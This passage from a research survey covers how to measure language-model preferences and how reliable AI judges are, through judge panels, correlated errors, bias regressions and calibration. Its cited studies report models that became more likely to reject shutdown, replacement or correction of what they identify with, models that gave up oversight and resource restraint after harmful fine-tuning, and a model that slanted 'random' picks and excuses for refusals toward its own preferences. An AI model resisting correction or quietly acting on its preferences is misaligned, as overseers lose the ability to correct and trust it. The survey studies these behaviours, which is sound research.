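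Such a test would also need unrelated questions as a control. Many of Zhong's trained models claimed to be conscious or to have feelings, but many of them also answered "yes" to any question. In Lindsey's own experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named a concept artificially inserted into their activations only about 20% of the time, and most other models did worse. Kaplan rejects self-description altogether as a way of detecting change, because the parameters that produce the description may themselves have changed.

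Training a model's self-description can also change its choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) taught versions of five models different answers to what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues that stated facts about its identity, such as when it would "end". Hao and Ho filtered any preference, intention or value judgement out of the dialogues.

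They then described a maintainer who planned to end one of these five things while keeping the others, and asked the model whether it approved. Every version became more likely to reject the plan that would end what it had learned to identify with. Compared with the models before this training, the rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for goals.

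The versions also serve as controls for one another. Of the 20 changes for non-matching plans, 14 were towards approval, whereas models that had become more protective in general would have rejected these plans more often too.

Questions about replacement showed the same pattern. Models trained to identify with their weights accepted being shut down in favour of an identical copy 74% of the time, but accepted an unrelated replacement only 18% of the time. Before this training, the models accepted the unrelated replacement slightly more often (58%) than the copy (47%). Fine-tuning can therefore greatly change a model's answers about shutdown without teaching it anything new about whether shutdown is good or bad.

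The dialogues may not be as neutral as Hao and Ho intended, because "you end" suggests something that most characters in human writing would resist. The models could be completing a familiar story rather than acquiring an interest in survival. Either way, anyone measuring a model's preferences about its own future should ask what the model considers itself to be. The versions that learned to identify with their preferences also became more likely to reject changes to those preferences, which could matter to a developer who later wants to correct the models.

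### Fine-tuning on harmless data as a baseline

Any fine-tuning may change a model, whatever the training data contain, so comparing a fine-tuned model with the original doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Comparing a prompt that has an added sentence about a hospital with one that has no added sentence has the same flaw. A suitable control is a *benign fine-tune*, a copy of the original model trained in the same way on harmless data, which serves the same purpose as adding a bland sentence to the prompt.

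Kaplan used a model-based judge to measure what happens when a model learns from bad medical advice. The two training sets had 6,000 questions each, one with correct answers and the other with subtly harmful ones. Kaplan then asked Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning turned on, about subjects other than medicine. Separate sets of questions tested whether it would decline money, access or autonomy that its task did not require, accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests.

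| Share of aligned answers | Untrained | Correct advice | Harmful advice | Change from fine-tuning as such | Change from harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines extra resources | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | +1.0 | −12.1 |
| Accepts oversight | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% | −2.9 | −2.7 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% | −8.5 | −16.3 |

The last two columns add up to the total change from the untrained model. For extra resources, the control makes little difference. For harmful requests, about a third of the 24.8-point drop appears after training on correct advice. That third is uncertain, because 35 requests are too few to reliably detect a difference of 8.5 points. The drop for oversight is small, and half of it also appears with correct advice, so it is weak evidence about the effect of harmful content.

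Llama 3.3 70B, a frozen model from another family, classified the answers. It gave the same label both times to 98.5% of the 600 answers it classified twice. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from each unchanged model, where the true difference must be zero. For the questions about extra resources, 2 of the 40 comparisons wrongly appeared significant, the number expected by chance at the 5% threshold.

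The classifier's errors still affect the size of a change. In a check on medical answers, it correctly labelled every safe one but recognised only 77% of the harmful ones. With reasoning turned off, it labelled 54% of the medical answers from the model trained entirely on harmful advice as harmful. If it also missed 23% of the harmful answers here, the true rate was about 0.54 / 0.77, or 70%. A constant error rate therefore shrinks the measured difference between versions, as in the earlier example of *methodical* and *poetic* answers.

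Judges also need a benign baseline, which is a copy trained on harmless data. In the opening example, the old version scored the old answers 50 and the new version scored them 60. If the benign copy scored them 57, then 7 of the 10 points of judge drift would come from fine-tuning itself and 3 from what the developer was trying to teach. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* compares each trained judge only with its base model, so it cannot separate these two effects. Its judges might have become more sensitive to length and order after almost any training.

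Comparing a fine-tuned model with even a good baseline measures the change for only one way of running the model. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Kaplan's Qwen model showed no detectable change in its willingness to decline extra resources, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning turned off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than the benign fine-tune. The model's activations also shifted steadily as the share of harmful data grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the change, though less than real reasoning did.

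The two results are equally genuine, since people use the model both ways. But a study that tests trained preferences in only one setting may be badly wrong about the other. Buchanan and Foster measured choices from a single token, which left no room for reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues turned off the models' separate reasoning mode for nearly all of their tests, although their constitutions called for written calculations. One of their models was the same Qwen3.5-9B, and its trained caution could be weaker or stronger with reasoning turned on.

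## Panels of judges and statistical correction

A frozen judge keeps its biases, but researchers can try to correct for them. One way is to use a *judge panel*, which combines the verdicts of several judge models, usually by majority vote, so that the others can outvote a judge that gets an item wrong. Another is to estimate each judge's biases statistically and subtract them. Either method can remove a bias that only some judges have, but a shared bias is much harder to remove, as the earlier jury's bias towards apologies showed.

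### Why researchers turned to panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed panels at a time when most evaluations relied on GPT-4 alone. Its panel combined three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), which judged whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The paper measured agreement with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On three datasets the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, while GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer than GPT-4's to the ranking by human voters, and the panel cost about an eighth as much to run.

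Part of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's poor prompt. On the dataset with the widest gap between them, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's kappa was also close to that of its best member on each dataset, 0.014 and 0.004 higher on two and 0.006 lower on the third. The panel's clearer benefit was fairness. On one dataset, every model got its most generous score, relative to human graders, when it judged itself. The differences between the panel's scores and the human scores varied less from model to model than those of any single judge, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

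### The arithmetic of majority voting

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose nine judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which has a probability of

Σ (from *k* = 5 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(9 − *k*) = 0.98,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of nine. Three such judges would be right 90% of the time. The same arithmetic makes poor judges worse: if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

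Now suppose that 10% of the items contain something that misleads every judge, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer. If each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, it must be right on 89% of the other items. The majority is almost always right on those items but always wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy is 90% instead of 98%. A hundred more judges of the same kind would not raise it above 90%.

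Statisticians summarise this loss with the *effective number of judges*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. Record each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, and write ρ for the average correlation between two judges' records. Averaging *n* judges then leaves 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as much random variation as it would if they were independent, so

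effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

In the example with the misleading items, ρ is 0.44, so nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent judges. This effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.3 here, however large the panel is. The formula describes averages, so it only roughly predicts the accuracy of majority votes. The example panel is about as accurate as three independent judges, although its effective number is two.

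### Nine judges that count as two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. The correct label in these three datasets is the one that most of 100 people chose. In RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two answers to a prompt.

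| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction on the first three datasets and 7 points short on RewardBench. The prediction already allows for each judge's typical mistakes and for three levels of difficulty, so hard items alone do not explain the shortfall. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected under independence.

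Some of these "errors" are debatable. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the MNLI items. If people split 55 to 45, nine judges that share the minority's reading count as making nine identical mistakes. But the effective number of judges was still only 2.7 on those 179 items, and it was lowest on RewardBench, so contested labels cannot explain most of the correlation.

The models' effective number of two should also be compared with four to six rather than nine, which still leaves a large gap. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels independently from the human answers to each item. These panels had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8, because many people also get difficult items wrong.

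The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but identifying that judge requires knowing the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, yet on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, less often than the panel, compared with 67.5% for the average judge. A researcher who does not know which judge to trust can therefore gain a few percentage points from a panel, which fits the results of Verga and colleagues.

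Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. It closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but made the panel less accurate on MNLI. When most judges share a mistake, such a method tends to count the mistake as correct and underestimate the accuracy of the judges that got the item right. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, added 0.2 points on MNLI. The stable methods closed 11% of the gap at best. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

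*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared distractions such as length, and tries to separate the two without an answer key. This reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. The same reduction on MNLI would take Kohli's panel from 28% wrong to about 20.5%, closing a third of the gap. Kohli expects such methods to meet the same limit but did not test this one. Without known answers, the method relies on assumptions about how quality and distractions affect the scores, which are hard to check for a new task.

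### Which judges to add

More judges of the same kind add very little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three sentence datasets, and the effective number was again between 2.0 and 2.2.

Li and colleagues also show that the number of people a panel is equivalent to depends on what the panel is for. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels. A judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both wrong by majority vote, but their different answers together give some information about how people disagree. At reproducing the whole split, 32 judges did as well as between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, and an unlimited number of similar judges would do as well as 4.0 at most. This second measure suits preference studies better. If half of human readers see a preference for the poem in an ambiguous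 reply and half see none, a good panel should show that split instead of forcing a majority.

Judges can be more accurate without being more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges (their effective number). Among the most capable judges the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies. This is partly expected because strong judges fail mainly on the hardest items, which are also hard for other strong judges. Mixed panels of frontier and open-weight judges had the largest effective number and the most accurate majority votes. Ignoring the correlation changed the outcome of a significance test in up to 28% of comparisons.

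Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues therefore chose judges by their errors. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and their errors 25% to 56% more varied. The improvement in accuracy may partly be luck, because Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same 1,000 items, and a gain of 0.1 points is a single item. The increase in variety is more convincing because it is larger.

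The simplest panel is one judge asked several times, but this barely improves accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors across samples was 0.94 to 0.97, so five samples were worth about 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

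Yang and colleagues predicted these results with a model in which each item has its own chance *q* of a correct vote. Across items, *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the judge's overall accuracy and *s* = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is close to 1, nearly every *q* is close to 0 or 1, so the judge repeats the same verdict however often it votes. On LLMBar, the predicted accuracy was typically off by 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independent votes. Panels of different models also fell short of what independence would predict.

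Repeated votes from the same judge can't reveal a stable bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always picks the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time but with one another only 76% of the time, so adding a second judge exposes disagreements that rerunning the first would miss.

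A better judge may help more than a larger panel, at least with position bias. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of those of the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, more accurate judges tended to change fewer verdicts (correlation −0.96). The best judge varied by dataset, with GLM-5.1 leading on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on a second dataset and mimo-v2-pro on a third.

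One judge can check another's reasoning instead of voting alongside it. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people chose option B, and then passed its reasoning to a second model for a final answer. The best checker depended on the cue. GPT-4o was the best of those tested against claims about majorities and experts, but when the user stated an opinion, adding GPT-4o gave slightly worse results than Qwen alone. Kimi-K2.5 resisted the majority claim best when it answered alone, with 87.5% accuracy, but reached only 40% when it checked Qwen's reasoning. Choosing the checker to suit each cue, which requires knowing in advance which bias is present, gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no check.

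### Judges that favour their own family

A panel's make-up can also favour one of the models under test. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) looked for *same-family preference*, extra support for answers by models from the judge's own family. This differs from self-preference because no judge compared its own answers. For 194 prompts, one judge from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared all six pairings of the families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. An answer got full support if it won in both orders and half if the winner changed with the order.

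Awuni and colleagues measure the Qwen judge's preference for Qwen's answers by comparing its support for those answers with the other judges' support for them. They show that comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other models' answers, the more obvious method, mostly measures how good the answers are. If Qwen writes the best answers, every judge will favour them, including the Qwen judge.

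| Family | Its own judge's support for it | Its own judge's support for the other families | Usual statistic | Other judges' support for it | Corrected statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

The differences are in percentage points and may be off by 0.1 because of rounding. The usual statistic makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge perfectly fair, although both give their own family the same extra support. The Yi judge's bias was hidden because Yi's answers were the weakest.

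The algebra is short. Write the support that judge *j* gives family *c* as

0.5 + *q*_c + γ_jc,

where *q* is the quality of the family's answers and γ is whatever is particular to that judge and that family. Both sets of terms are defined to average zero, so with four families the mean of the other three is minus a third of the one left out. The usual statistic therefore equals 4/3 × (*q* + γ), and the corrected one equals 4/3 × γ. Across the four families, the usual statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

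The same-family effect averaged 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4) and barely changed when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for length, style and the verdicts of two human readers. Familiarity may explain much of it. A typical token in an answer had a probability of about 50% for a judge from the same family and 25% for one from another family, and adjusting for token probability reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an association, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

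Swapping the order of the answers changed these judges' verdicts in 55.4% of comparisons. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, would change its verdict in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases, which is never more than half. The Gemma judge changed 78.8% of its verdicts, the rate expected if it ignored the answers' content and chose the first one 88% of the time. A changed verdict counts as half support for each side, so position bias also reduces the measured family preference.

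Awuni and colleagues report that a panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different outcome from the balanced four-judge panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference may not explain all of those changes. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, and using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3%, largely because of position bias. A panel of the same size with no family ties would show how many outcomes change when the judges change for other reasons.

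### Estimating biases with a regression

A panel's votes also contain information about the judges, which a majority vote discards. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, fits a regression in which each score depends on the judge, the model that wrote the answer, the question and features such as length. The method is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. It also assumes that judges of the same type are somewhat alike, which pulls the estimate for a judge with little data towards the average for its type.

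The regression can separate noise from systematic disagreement. Dubois and colleagues describe graders whose scores agree less than chance would predict. The regression shows that the human graders give higher marks throughout, and agreement rises substantially once it adjusts for each grader's leniency. All their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real judges.

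The same approach works for preferences. Suppose several subject models choose between the poem and the temperatures and answer in their own words, and several judges label each reply. Let *y* be 1 if a judge labels a reply as choosing the poem and 0 if it labels it as choosing the temperatures. Let *W* be 1 if the prompt contains the sentence about the hospital and 0 if it contains the bland sentence about the spreadsheet. Let *O* be +1 if the poem comes first and −1 if it comes second. Then

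log-odds of (*y* = 1) = α + *a*ₛ + *g*ⱼ + *f*ₛⱼ + (β + *b*ₛ)*W* + (δ + *d*ₛ)*O* + *r*ₖ,

where *s* stands for the subject, *j* for the judge and *k* for the reply.

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | The average subject's lean towards the poem, as the average judge reads it, with the bland sentence and no effect of order | 0.75, or 68% |
| *a*ₛ | How much more than average subject *s* leans towards the poem | +0.50 raises 68% to 78% |
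| *g*ⱼ | How much more readily than average judge *j* sees a choice of the poem | −0.30 lowers 68% to 61% |
| *f*ₛⱼ | Anything particular to judge *j* reading subject *s*, such as a shared family | +0.20 raises 68% to 72% |
| β | The average effect of the hospital sentence | −0.35 lowers 68% to 60% |
| *b*ₛ | How far subject *s* departs from that average effect | +0.35 means the sentence has no effect on this subject |
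| δ | The average push from listing the poem first | 0.90 gives 84% when it is first and 46% when it is second |
| *d*ₛ | How far subject *s* departs from that average push | −0.90 means that order has no effect on this subject |
| *r*ₖ | Whatever is particular to reply *k* and affects every judge that reads it | An unusually clear choice of the poem has a high value |

The terms for individual subjects matter because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) fits a similar regression to models' moral verdicts on stories in English and Chinese. The story's language had an average effect close to zero, but some models judged Chinese stories more leniently and others judged them more harshly. Likewise, a preference study that estimated only β could report no effect from the hospital sentence even if it moved half the subjects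 one way and half the other.

The term for each reply, *r*ₖ, accounts for several judges labeling the same reply. If four judges read the same 100 replies, they produce 400 labels, but the subject made only 100 choices. Without *r*ₖ, the regression would treat the labels as 400 independent pieces of evidence and overstate the certainty of the results.

This correction works only if the data are *crossed*, meaning that every judge reads replies from every subject under both wordings and in both orders. If one judge reads only Claude's replies and another only GPT's, the regression can estimate only the sum of *a*ₛ and *g*ⱼ, so it cannot separate a subject's preference for poetry from a judge's tendency to report one. Self-judging is the extreme case, because each subject's replies are read only by the subject itself. Estimating same-family preference also requires that each subject have at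 least one judge from its own family and several from others.

Six subjects, two wordings, two orders and 50 repetitions would give 1,200 replies, and four judges would produce 4,800 labels. Each wording would have 600 replies, slightly more than the 560 calculated earlier as necessary to detect a fall from 68% to 60%. That is enough to detect an average effect across these six subjects, but too few to estimate each subject's reaction precisely. The judges should not see the original prompt, because the hospital sentence might influence how they read the reply as well as what the subject chose. Replies that choose neither task need a separate analysis or a model with three outcomes.

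*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) explains judges' votes on one large dataset with terms for the order of the answers, the models compared and the type of question. Another dataset has only 169 observations from two models, so the final regression for the judges is simpler. It keeps the order and features of the answers but has no terms for individual models or questions.

To cover more than one pair of tasks, a researcher can replace α + *a*ₛ with the difference between the subject's utility scores for the two tasks in each pair, which turns the regression into an extended Bradley–Terry model. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) applies such a model to people's comparisons of artificial voices, with terms for each listener's order bias and how much they like each system.

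The regression corrects only for differences between judges. If every judge mistakes enthusiasm for a choice of the poem to the same degree, the whole bias ends up in α and no *g*ⱼ looks unusual. The data can't separate shared bias from α, because raising α by 1 and lowering every *g*ⱼ by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. The researcher sets the average *g*ⱼ to zero for convenience, and the average judge may be far from the truth.

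### Calibrating judges against people

Finding a shared bias requires evidence from outside the panel, usually human labels. When a *calibrated* judge is 80% confident that people will prefer the first answer, they prefer it 80% of the time. A judge can be calibrated overall but not within particular groups of cases. For example, it may be 80% confident whenever the first answer is much longer, although people prefer those answers only 65% of the time, and offset this by being underconfident elsewhere. *Multicalibration* requires a judge to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups.

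*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) defines a judge's bias in a group as the largest average gap, at any level of confidence, between the judge's predictions and people's choices. Its method, CallM, adjusts the judge's confidence afterwards without changing the judge. It learns where the judge tends to be wrong from comparisons with human labels, using the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. It can therefore correct a bias that nobody has named, if the summary contains some sign of that bias.

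On five datasets, CallM reduced position bias by a median of 64%, length bias by 60% and same-family bias by 46%. It raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 points on average. Telling the method which biases to look for helped further, especially with length. Most of the rival methods used no human labels, which put them at a disadvantage, but CallM also did better than simpler corrections that used them. The gains were largest on the datasets with tens of thousands of human-labelled comparisons, which few preference studies have. A rival did better in three cases, all on the two smallest datasets, which had about 3,000 and 700 comparisons.

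The method also takes human choices as the standard, so if people are biased toward long answers, a perfectly multicalibrated judge will be too.

### When there is no correct answer

Kohli's effective number depends on an answer key, because judges' errors can only be identified by comparison with correct answers. Questions about preferences often have no key. Nine judges might agree that a reply favours the poem because it clearly does or because they all tend to read warmth as preference, and their agreement would look the same either way.

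Methods that reward agreement between judges can reinforce the biases they share. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to adjust each judge's Elo updates towards the judges' consensus. On a set of 100 prompts, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But they acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the consensus becomes a "bias average" and the method may reinforce it.

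Researchers can create an answer key for one part of the problem, which is how judges read replies. They could tell a subject which task to choose, ask it to answer in its usual style, and check whether each judge identifies the choice. They could then estimate ρ for reading replies from the judges' errors, and use the labelled replies to calibrate the judges. Instructed replies may be clearer than natural ones, so people should also label a sample of natural replies, which would show how often human readers disagree.

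The preference itself has no similar answer key. Calibrating a judge to people's taste in tasks would replace the model's preference with theirs. Asking nine other models what Claude would rather do would produce nine guesses, probably with correlated errors.

A larger panel also does not reduce the uncertainty in the subject's choices. If a subject chooses the poem in 68% of 50 replies, the standard error is 6.6 points even if the judges classify every reply correctly. A panel cannot correct the subject's own position bias either. If the subject picked the poem only because it was listed first, all nine judges will correctly report that the subject chose the poem.

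## Whether stated preferences predict what the model does

A model can say it would rather save 1,000 people than one by typing a single letter. If that answer reflects more than a habit of responding to such questions, the preference should also affect what the model does when nobody asks about it. For example, the model might write a better essay when the lives depend on it, or recommend the cause to a user. Coherent scores and a larger panel of judges cannot show whether this happens, because both only describe the model's answers.

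### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman used preferred outcomes as rewards. They first fitted Thurstone utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and political policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% for every model and area, so the preferences were coherent by the usual tests.

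For imaginary competitions, the models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compared the two pieces in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided which was better.

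Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. That result is hard to interpret on its own, because the models might already have been writing as well as they could, the judges might have missed real improvements, or the models might have ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three positive controls, comparisons where a working experiment should find a difference.

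| Piece whose wins are counted | Piece it competes with | Win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Prompt urges maximum effort | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
| Written for a harmful cause | Written for no stated cause | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

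The effort control shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. The tasks were chosen deliberately. Ackerman explains in the post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that urging the models to try harder did not improve their scores on standard science, maths and coding tests, where they apparently already perform as well as they can. The "world-class" control shows that changing even one word can have a visible effect. The harmful causes, such as research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups, appeared in the same kind of sentence as the rewards, so the models were not ignoring that sentence.

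In log-odds, the 76.8% for effort is 1.20, and the top of the interval for preferred outcomes, 53.6%, is 0.14. A preferred outcome therefore had at most about an eighth of the effect of telling the models to try harder. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not change the result.

The harmful-cause control is less convincing than the other two. It compares a prompt that has a sponsor and a cause with one that has neither, so it lacks a bland control like the spreadsheet sentence described earlier. Zhou and Ackerman also removed refusals before the comparison, so the 40.5% covers only cases where a model agreed to help.

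One exception to the main result is that in the 10% of pairs with the widest utility gap, the piece for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traces this to the political policies, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low, such as a nationwide abortion ban and a broader death penalty. They did not write better for preferred policies than when given no outcome. Strong dislikes may therefore affect a model's work even if likes do not, perhaps because the most disliked policies trigger the same training as the harmful causes.

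Many of the pairs differed in both how many people would be saved and who they were. A model that ranked saving 1,000 Buddhists far above saving one still wrote no better for the 1,000. Developers presumably want models to prefer saving more people, so it is hard to explain the result by calling the preferences odd accidents of training.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not motivate models as desires motivate people. Training may instead have taught the models to do all ordinary work equally well, regardless of what depends on it, just as a conscientious translator might translate equally well for a charity they love and one they dislike. The experiment cannot show whether the models lack such desires or have them but keep them from affecting their work.

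It could also have missed small effects, since the judges declared a tie in more than half of the pairs. The seven models did not include the most capable ones available. A model could also act on a preference in ways other than changing the quality of its writing, such as choosing one action over another or refusing to help.

### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested these other kinds of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs drawn from a list of 72, and turned the choices into Elo ratings. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The Elo ratings and the direct rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 in every model.

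In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked the model which of two recipients to donate to. The model's advice correlated with its preferences at 0.94 to 0.98, and at 0.80 to 0.91 when the user asked how to divide $100,000.

The advice matters to users, who may not know that the model favours some charities. It is weaker evidence that a preference drives behaviour, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. Anything that sways one answer, such as a familiar name or a belief about which charity is more effective, will probably sway the other. The pairwise advice matched the preference ratings more closely than the direct rankings did.

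Refusals are further removed from the original question. Slama and colleagues repeated each request for advice up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they rated lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Training that makes a model cautious about controversial groups could still explain these correlations, by both lowering those groups' ratings and increasing refusals.

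The researchers measured performance with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the models that correct answers would win money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. In one of the two models with a positive effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The correlation between preference and accuracy was still 0.64, because correlation measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference rather than how much it rises.

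One model also refused more of these reading questions when the money would go to a recipient it disliked. For those recipients, it was more likely to object that answering would be cheating, although the competition was the same for every recipient. The reason a model gives for refusing can therefore differ from what caused the refusal.

Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks in which the models used tools, but this part of the study could only have detected large effects and would have missed one as small as the effect on BoolQ. It compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite, with five attempts at each of 53 general tasks and 16 security tasks. If half the attempts succeeded, success rates would have had to differ by about 5 percentage points on the general tasks, or 10 on the security tasks, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting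 the difference.

### Choices that should not depend on preferences

A stronger test is to ask a model to ignore its preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities, such as a hike or a hunting trip, from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a group of friends asked the model to settle an argument by picking one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 picked the activities it had rated highly much more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it.

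The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the exact time and use the digits as a source of randomness. GPT-5.5 often decided what the digits would mean only after seeing them. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model had a tool that flipped a coin. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this test when they reasoned at length.

The models might have been picking the activities they thought best for the friends. To test this, Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user. The models' own preferences usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out that the models were picking for the friends' benefit.

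Another experiment measured persistence. The researchers told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With at most 17 recipients, only correlations of about 0.48 or higher are statistically significant, so the Claude result is fairly good evidence and the Gemini result is only suggestive.

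These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. A slight preference can decide a choice between otherwise equal options, as the apologies did, but may be too weak to improve an essay. If so, a utility score could predict which activity a model picks for a stranger but not how well the model works.

### Liking a task and doing it well

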